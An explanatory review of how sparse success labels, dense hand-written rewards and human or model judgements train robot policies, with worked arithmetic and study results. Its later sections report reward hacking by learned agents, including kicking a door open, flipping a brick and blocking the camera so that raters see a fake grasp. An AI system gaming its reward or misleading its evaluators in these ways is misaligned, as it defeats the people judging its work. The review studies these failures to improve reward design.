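If one attempt out of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success has an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure has one of about −0.4. Training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. If four of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has one of −1, so a rare success has a larger effect on training than a common one.

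A success signal alone assigns credit crudely. If an arm grasps a bowl well but drops it at the end, training makes the good grasp less likely too. The method relies on good grasps appearing more often in successes than in failures, over many attempts.

When all eight attempts in a group have the same outcome, every advantage is 0, so Li and colleagues discard the group and sample another. This requires many more attempts when success is rare. Collecting 64 groups with mixed outcomes would take about 6,600 attempts at a 1% success rate, but only about 615 at 20%. On a real arm with 30-second attempts, that would take about 55 hours at the lower rate and 5 hours at the higher one.

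The policy was a version of OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA, and the benchmark was LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The table gives success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

| Demonstrations per task | All four groups of tasks: before → after | Long tasks only: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0%, so training could not start | 0%, so training could not start |
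| 1 | 48.9% → 96.9% | 17.3% → 91.7% |
| 50 | 91.0% → 99.1% | 86.5% → 98.5% |

One demonstration per task was enough to make the success signal useful, even though the policy still failed most of the long tasks. Without demonstrations, the VLA's general pretraining was not enough, because the VLA never succeeded on these tasks. The argument for dense rewards therefore still applies to a pretrained policy that never succeeds on the new task.

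These results do not show that the method is fast enough for a real robot. Li and colleagues plot up to 300 training steps for the long tasks. If each step used 64 starting situations with eight attempts each, training would take about 154,000 attempts, not counting discarded groups. At 30 seconds per attempt, one arm would need 53 days.

The policies were trained in simulation and then moved to real arms. Across four real tasks with 50 trials each, success rose from 17.5% to 38.5%. The outcome signal clearly helped, but the final policies still failed in most trials.

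### Outcome labels from people on real robots

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used people's judgements to improve a VLA on much longer real tasks. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe its method, RECAP, which trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the label determines the reward:

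- 0 at the last step of a success
- −C at the last step of a failure, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

Without discounting, the return from any step of a successful attempt is minus the number of steps that remain. The same rule works for folding laundry and making coffee, and people have to judge only the outcome.

RECAP's value function is a vision-language model that takes in the current images and the instruction. It divides the possible returns into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. Its loss for an episode is:

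L = −Σ log p(bin of the actual return from step t | images at step t, instruction)

The sum runs over all steps, and the target at each step is what happened in the rest of that episode, so one label immediately gives a target for every step. The update described earlier instead uses the estimate at the next state as its target, so a success takes several passes to affect early steps.

RECAP calculates an action's advantage by adding the rewards over the next few steps to the value of the state afterwards, then subtracting the value of the state before. Suppose values run from −1 for failure to 0 for immediate success, and success from the current state would be worth −0.3. If 20% of attempts from this state fail, its value is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.44. If the robot then fumbles a cup and the chance of failure rises to 50%, the value falls to −0.65. The fumble's advantage is about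 −0.21, even if the robot recovers and the person labels the whole attempt a success.

Using a learned value function to estimate each action's advantage makes better use of each label than giving every action in an attempt the same score. A good grasp in a failed attempt can still have a positive advantage, provided the value function has learned from enough attempts to predict that the grasp makes success more likely.

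During training, the policy receives an extra text input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. It learns from both kinds of action, so failed attempts also contribute. When the robot works on its own, the input is always "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that did better in the past. RECAP marks all human corrections as positive.

Amin and colleagues tested the method on two robot arms that fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The time limits ranged from 200 to 600 seconds per attempt. After the policy learned from its own attempts, it completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as before, and its failure rate roughly halved. Success rates were above 90% on all tasks except varied laundry.

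The robots got better at folding T-shirts and shorts without any human corrections. They made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50%. Each round took at most 17 hours of robot time, or about four hours on four robots, not counting resets. For box assembly, each round had 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

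Labels could also remove a specific mistake. In a stricter folding test, an attempt counted as a success only if the shirt's collar faced up, and the starting policy often left it facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time, again without corrections or new demonstrations. A yes-or-no label was enough here because the policy already folded the shirt correctly in some attempts.

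RECAP's results show that outcome labels can teach a pretrained policy within a practical amount of robot time. They do not show that labels teach faster than a dense hand-written reward, because Amin and colleagues did not train a policy with one. Such a reward would be hard to write for varied laundry.

The RECAP experiments compared different ways of using the same data. Two standard methods, trained on the attempts that RECAP had collected, barely improved on the starting policy at folding T-shirts and shorts. How quickly a policy learns from success labels therefore depends a great deal on the algorithm.

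RECAP also depends on a good starting policy. It explores mainly through randomness in the policy's actions and through human corrections, an approach Amin and colleagues consider reasonable when the policy already behaves sensibly. People still have to label the attempts and reset the scene.

A trained model can do the labelling, as in the RoboReward and Robometer experiments on real arms. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several other VLA training methods in which a model supplies a dense reward, including one that derives progress from a learned model of how the scene changes. Those methods don't need a person or simulator code to judge the outcome, but their learning speed also depends on the model's errors.

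### Sparse and dense rewards on the same task

A fair comparison of learning speed keeps the task, algorithm and starting policy the same and changes only the reward. It also measures success rather than total reward, since the two rewards use different scales.

*Refined Policy Distillation* (2025) comes close to this standard. It trained policies on six simulated arm tasks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, once with ManiSkill2's dense rewards and once with a sparse reward of 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 at all other steps. With the sparse reward, PPO learned nothing on most of the tasks and failed at some that it learned well with the dense reward. This is good evidence that dense rewards matter for an agent that starts from scratch.

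The same experiments also tested an alternative to dense rewards, in which the new policy learned to follow the actions of a VLA teacher. With the teacher, the policy succeeded with the sparse reward on most of the tasks where PPO alone had failed, because it reached success often enough for the reward to become useful. However, the teacher also needed training, and a comparison that leaves out this training favours the sparse reward.

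Recorded examples do not always make a sparse reward sufficient for learning. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) trained simulated robot hands with two earlier methods that combine reinforcement learning with recorded data. Both failed with only a sparse reward. With a dense hand-written reward, both began to learn, but neither became reliable. They scored 0.19 and 0.38 on average, and the second score varied widely between runs.

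When an agent can find success by chance, a sparse reward may slow learning without lowering final performance. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation in a measuring instrument, using either a sparse or a dense reward. Both gave 100 points for reaching the target. The sparse reward also subtracted 1 point per step, while the dense reward scored the direction and size of each movement. Over five runs with each reward, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but reached the same final performance. The comparison is fair, although turning a crystal is simpler than handling loose objects.

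A test on video models rather than robots suggests that the starting success rate matters. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models to solve puzzles by generating video, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. On mazes, success rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about connecting coloured dots, it went from 2.4% to 2.5%. The puzzles also differ in other ways, so the starting rate may not fully explain the difference in improvement.

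Dense guidance seems to add less when a robot policy already succeeds often. *DenseReward* (2026) fine-tuned π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO with PPO. One version used only the simulator's success signal, and the other added a learned progress reward, scaled so that its total was comparable to the reward for success. Results with the progress reward were "competitive or improved", which suggests that the gain was not consistent. The comparison is fair for learned guidance, but it did not include a hand-written dense reward.

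The Robomimic test gives similar evidence. For a policy that started from demonstrations, the simulator's yes-or-no reward worked slightly better than learned progress scores. On a simple task, a policy trained from scratch with success examples can also keep up with one trained on a dense hand-written reward, as VICE did on Pusher.

In all of these comparisons except VICE's, code decided whether an attempt had succeeded. Those comparisons are fair tests of sparse against dense rewards, but they do not test labels from people or from a classifier trained on people's labels, which would contain errors.

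### When guidance points the wrong way

A dense hand-written reward can slow learning if it favours one way of doing a task when a better way exists. ManiSkill's cabinet reward, which Mu and colleagues reproduce, penalises the gripper for turning away from a set of preferred grasping angles. A gripper that is 60 degrees from the nearest preferred angle loses 1 point per step. According to a comment in the code, the calculation of these angles works only for horizontal and vertical handles, so on a diagonal handle the reward would guide the gripper towards the wrong angle.

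Potential-based shaping would stop such guidance from changing which policy is best, but the guidance could still lead the agent to explore the wrong angles first.

A success signal rewards any method that completes the task. In one simulated task in *SimpleVLA-RL*, the robot had to move a can next to a pot, and every demonstration showed it grasping and lifting the can. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. Both methods earned a reward of 1, so the reward did not favor grasping, which was slower. A dense reward for grasping would have discouraged pushing.

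But the method a robot finds easily may not be the one people want. Mu and colleagues left single-door cabinets out of their tests because a robot readily learned from a sparse reward to open them by kicking the side of the door. The kick counted as a success because the success condition checked only that the door was open and had stopped moving.

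## What happens when the labels or the code are wrong

The agent that kicked the cabinet door open earned full reward because the success test didn't specify how the door should open. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, so a better algorithm would not fix it. Reward code and human labels can both misrepresent a task, but their errors tend to differ.

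### Mistakes in reward code

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only stacking, the arm learned nothing, because it almost never stacked the bricks by chance. So they added rewards for the earlier stages.

| Stage | What the code checks | Reward |
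|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

In the full version, the reward also rises smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carries the brick towards the other one.

While they were designing this reward, one arm flipped the brick instead of lifting it, because the code used the wrong reference point on the brick to detect a grasp. If that point is on the underside, for example, turning the brick over raises it without a grasp. Another learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. A third held the brick but never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before earning the stacking reward.

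The final values show how this last failure can happen. With 100 steps left, holding the brick earns 25 points, or up to 50 in the smooth version. Stacking it earns nearly 100, but dropping it in the attempt earns little or nothing. An arm that succeeds in fewer than a quarter of its tries (or half, in the smooth version) can therefore earn more by holding on. The best policy still stacks the bricks, but an arm that is still learning may never practise stacking enough to find it.

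The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. Popov and colleagues also found that they could drop the intermediate rewards and reward only stacking if training episodes began at random points along a successful attempt. This required a controller or a person who could already do the task.

Such mistakes still happen with newer tools. In 2026 experiments with the Reward Design Agent, code written by GPT-5 led a humanoid to lean its torso on a package it was supposed to push with its hands.

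### Thirty experts and four numbers

Experts also make mistakes with much simpler rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

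Each participant chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards specified the task correctly, meaning that the best policy under the reward did the task properly. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did.

One participant chose a reward of −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

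By a rough calculation, when food and water are nine steps apart, the agent earns more by staying at the water than by making even a lucky trip to the food. Staying earns 0.3 on most steps and −1 on a few, or about 0.17 per step on average. A lucky trip earns 2.7 on the way, about 10 while eating, and −9 on the thirsty walk back, which comes to 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. On about 60% of trips, the agent becomes thirsty before it can eat.

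Most participants (83%) chose reward values by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, although the algorithm maximises their sum. Almost all participants (97%) added guidance, even though every available algorithm could learn the task from a simple reward for not being hungry.

Trial and error can also fit a reward to one learning algorithm. In one study, 22 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had tried but not submitted another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate test, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (Kendall's τ = 0.07).

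The study covers one toy task and mostly student participants, so the 53% figure doesn't estimate how often professional robot rewards are wrong. But a real robot's reward usually has more than four numbers, and its designer can't check them by computing the best policy.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training driving policies and examined ten of the reward functions in detail. They were able to compare the total rewards for staying parked and for driving well until a crash halfway under nine of the ten. Seven of those nine gave a higher total to the drive that ended in a crash.

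A hand-written reward function can score a crash higher than staying parked if the reward for progress outweighs the penalty for a collision. If the code gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 2 for a collision, a car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip gets 5 − 2 = 3 points, while a parked car gets 0.

With a penalty of 100, the crash earns −95 and the parked car does better. But the reward still implies an acceptable crash rate. If p is the chance of completing the trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when:

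10p − 95(1 − p) = 0

The solution is p = 0.905, or 9.5 completed trips per crash. The car drives 100 km per crash, counting the half trip that ends in the crash. Any policy that crashes less often scores better than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues calculated this distance for the nine rewards. Even the strictest reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

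A realistic collision penalty can stop a policy from learning to drive, because an untrained policy crashes so often that it earns the most reward by staying parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

### Mistakes in labels

People who label videos can misjudge what happened, even though they don't have to turn success into numbers. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared video clips to train a reward model. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI corrected this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

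More raters might not have helped. If three raters are each right 88% of the time, about the human accuracy on Du and colleagues' household tasks, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 96% of the time. But if the robot's hand hides the object from all three, they will probably make the same mistake. A second camera or a sensor in the hand would help more than another rater.

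Independent mistakes do less damage because a classifier can average over many labels. If raters mislabel 12% of both successes and failures at random, a well-fitted classifier gives clear successes a success probability of about 0.88 and clear failures about 0.12, so successes still rank higher. But at an error rate of 20%, clear successes would score only 0.80, and PAKT's threshold of 0.85 would reject all of them.

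Raters can also disagree because the instruction is unclear. "Put the mug on the coaster" doesn't specify whether a mug that hangs over the edge counts. If half the raters accept such a mug, the classifier gives it a success probability of about 0.5. It then counts as a success at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.85, so whoever sets the threshold decides whether an overhanging mug is acceptable. A written rule with example images would settle the question before labelling starts.

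### The same accuracy, mostly false rewards

How much harm a classifier's errors do depends on how often the policy succeeds. Let q be the policy's success rate, t the share of successes that the classifier recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The share of rewards that go to failures is:

f(1 − q) / [f(1 − q) + tq]

The table applies this to a classifier that is right about 95% of the successes and 95% of the failures.

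| Policy's success rate | Rewarded successes per 1,000 attempts | Rewarded failures per 1,000 attempts | Share of rewards that go to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 90% | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |

False rewards are therefore most common at the start of training. Demonstrations reduce the problem by raising the initial success rate. A stricter threshold also helps. If it lowers t to 70% and f to 0.5%, a policy that succeeds 5% of the time gets only 12% of its rewards for failures, but it also loses about a quarter of its rewards for real successes.

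Learning can still work when half the rewards are false. If each success has a 95% chance of a reward and every kind of failure has only a 5% chance, training still favours success.

The result is very different if the errors all fall on one behaviour. At a 5% success rate, the 47.5 false rewards per 1,000 attempts could all come from attempts in which the gripper hides the mug from the camera. Hiding the mug would then earn a reward every time, while a real success would earn one only 95% of the time. This would train the policy to hide the mug, even though the classifier's accuracy is the same in both cases.

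### Experiments with deliberate errors

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) added random errors to the reward for a simulated arm that had to reach a target position. They trained the arm using DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, with goal relabelling, which treats a position the arm reached as if it had been the target. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives (rewarded failures) rose.

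Part of this difference probably comes from the base rate of success. If an arm spends 5 of 50 steps at the target, a 10% false-positive rate adds 4.5 false rewards on average, while a 10% false-negative rate removes only 0.5 real ones. In fixed-length episodes, evenly spread errors of either kind leave the best policy unchanged, provided that successes still earn more on average than failures. The false positives mainly add noise that makes real successes harder to detect.

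Lin and colleagues then designed a reward with no false positives. It is positive only if the camera image exactly matches the goal image. Such matches almost never happen by themselves, so the method creates them by goal relabelling and balances them against the negative examples. It also discards negative examples that the value function suggests are successes. On a simulated rope-pushing task, this worked nearly as well as a reward based on the rope's true position, while three rewards based on learned image features failed.

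False negatives still did harm. On a real Sawyer arm, a version without the balancing and filtering did much worse and eventually became unstable. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its many negative rewards. They ran each experiment only twice, so small differences between methods mean little.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the harm from false positives in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They trained an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a character must collect a key and leave through a door. The agent learned with PPO and a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states, and some versions also received a simulated reward for following written instructions.

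| Reward for following instructions | Area under the reward curve (higher is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.61 | 100% |
| Small extra rewards near the target positions | 0.18 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for later instructions before earlier ones are complete | 0.05 | 16.7% |

The character could earn the small extra rewards by falling off a cliff, because it passed close enough to a target on the way down. When the order of instructions didn't matter, it kept going to the door without the key.

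Huang and colleagues treat the version with no instruction reward as one in which every success is a false negative. By that comparison, false positives did far more harm than false negatives. But the agent could solve the task with the curiosity bonus alone. Without the bonus, PPO's success rate was 0% with no instruction reward and 100% with the correct one, so missing every success would have made it fail completely. False negatives do little harm only if the agent has another source of guidance or still receives some of its rewards.

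They also tested real vision-language rewards, which compare an agent's behaviour with a written instruction. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, about 98% of the reward models' success labels were correct in validation. Yet agents trained with these models scored 9.4 and 10.8, compared with 16.8 for PPO without them. This was partly because the agents reached situations that were not in the validation set, and partly because the instructions did not cover what to do when a zombie attacked.

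Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, gives a reward once, when the model's score passes a strict threshold. It then reduces the reward for instructions that the model detects too often:

reward = max(1 − share of steps on which the model detects success, 0)

An instruction earns less reward the more often the model detects it, so one detected on 5% of steps earns 0.95 and one detected on 60% earns 0.40. This treats frequent rewards as a sign of false positives, which they are only when success should be rare. On a navigation task in Minigrid, a simple grid world, the change raised one agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5, compared with 24.9 for PPO alone. In Crafter, the same agent's score fell from 9.4 to 8.0 because survival depends on repeating actions such as drinking.

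These experiments used games rather than robots. They support using stricter thresholds when false positives are common, but the exact losses are unlikely to be the same on a real robot arm.

### What a success label leaves out

A success label for the mug task records only whether the mug is on the coaster, not how hard the gripper squeezed, how long the attempt took, or whether the arm knocked over a glass. Training does not correct behavior that has no effect on the reward. Knox and colleagues give a similar example for code, in which a car rewarded only for progress may accelerate harshly because the reward leaves out passenger comfort.

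Telling raters to count damage as failure helps, but every kind of failure then counts the same. In the table, the fast policy breaks a glass in 5% of its attempts, always while delivering the mug.

| Policy | Mug delivered | Glass broken | Average label if damage is ignored | Average label if damage counts as failure | Average if each broken glass costs 10 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
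| Fast | 97% | 5% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The fast policy still scores best when damage counts as failure, because a broken glass lowers the score no more than a missed delivery does. Only the last column reflects the preferences of an owner who would rather repeat ten deliveries than replace one glass.

Raters also can't see some problems, such as excess force or an object that falls outside the camera's view. If the robot breaks a glass once in 1,000 attempts, 200 labelled attempts will probably include no broken glass.

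Unlike code, people can react to harm that nobody listed in advance. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose reward depends on the type of terrain its software recognises. When the robot meets lava, which its designer never considered, the software produces a meaningless classification and an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive into the lava. A person watching would see the danger, but the reward changes only if the labelling rules let that person mark the attempt as a failure.

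### Labels for success, code for the costs

A reward can combine human labels for the outcome with coded penalties for things that a robot's sensors or clock can measure. Lei and colleagues trained real robots this way, using a keypress to mark success and small coded penalties for time and jittery movement. Calculating these penalties did not require locating the towel or box that the robot was folding.

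Robometer replaces the person with a trained model and also penalises every step. Finishing sooner therefore gives a higher total reward, but the reward does not penalise force or damage.

RECAP subtracts 1 point for each step and C points for a failed attempt, so the choice of C sets the tradeoff between speed and reliability, much as the collision penalty does for a car. If C were 500, saving 20 steps would be worth about as much as reducing the chance of failure by 4 percentage points.

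An engineer could add a force penalty in the same way, but would need to choose its weight with similar care. For example, an arm might get 1 point for inserting a memory module and lose 0.02 for each step on which the force exceeds a limit. A successful insertion with ten such steps scores 0.8, so the arm can score more by being gentler. With a penalty of 0.2, the same insertion scores −1, which is worse than the 0 an arm gets for never touching the slot.

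If the arm must never exceed a certain force, a safety stop is more reliable than a penalty, because other rewards can outweigh the penalty. The stop should end the attempt without giving the success reward. As with the log p reward, the negative reward from further steps must not be so large that triggering the stop gives a higher total reward than continuing.

### Finding and correcting the error

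Engineers can find some errors in reward code before training. They can take two attempts where everyone would agree which is better, such as a parked car and a crash, and calculate the total reward for each to check that the better one scores higher. Knox and colleagues also suggest a check after training, in which engineers remove only the bad behaviour from a recorded episode and compare the totals. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

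The correction may then take one line of code. If the system stored the states the robot visited, it can recalculate old rewards with the new code. But the experts' failures with four numbers show that readable code can still be hard to understand, and a change that fixes one bad behaviour may create another. Knox and colleagues warn against adjusting the true reward just to make a particular algorithm learn faster. They recommend keeping any reward added as guidance separate from the true reward and reporting both totals.

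People have to look for examples of a classifier's errors because they can't trace those errors to a faulty line of code. This takes many labels when errors are rare. To be 95% confident that a classifier accepts fewer than 1% of a policy's failures as successes, a person would have to check about 300 failures and find that the classifier rejected them all. At 30 seconds per attempt, 300 failures take 2.5 hours of robot time, and the result holds only for the policy that produced them.

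Adding the misclassified images to the training data and retraining usually fixes the classifier's errors on similar images, but it may also lower the scores of real successes. The classifier therefore must be retested on both successes and failures, and it may need a new threshold. If the definition of success has changed, people also have to review the old labels. They can do this from stored video without running the robot again, if the video shows what the new definition requires.

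Labels can also help find mistakes in reward code. If people agree that one recorded attempt is better than another but the code gives it a lower total reward, the code is wrong about that pair. Checking code this way takes far fewer judgements than training a reward model, and the engineer can still correct the reward by editing the code. OpenAI reported that learning from human feedback sometimes worked better than learning from the environment's normal reward, because the feedback shaped the reward better than the environment's programmer had.
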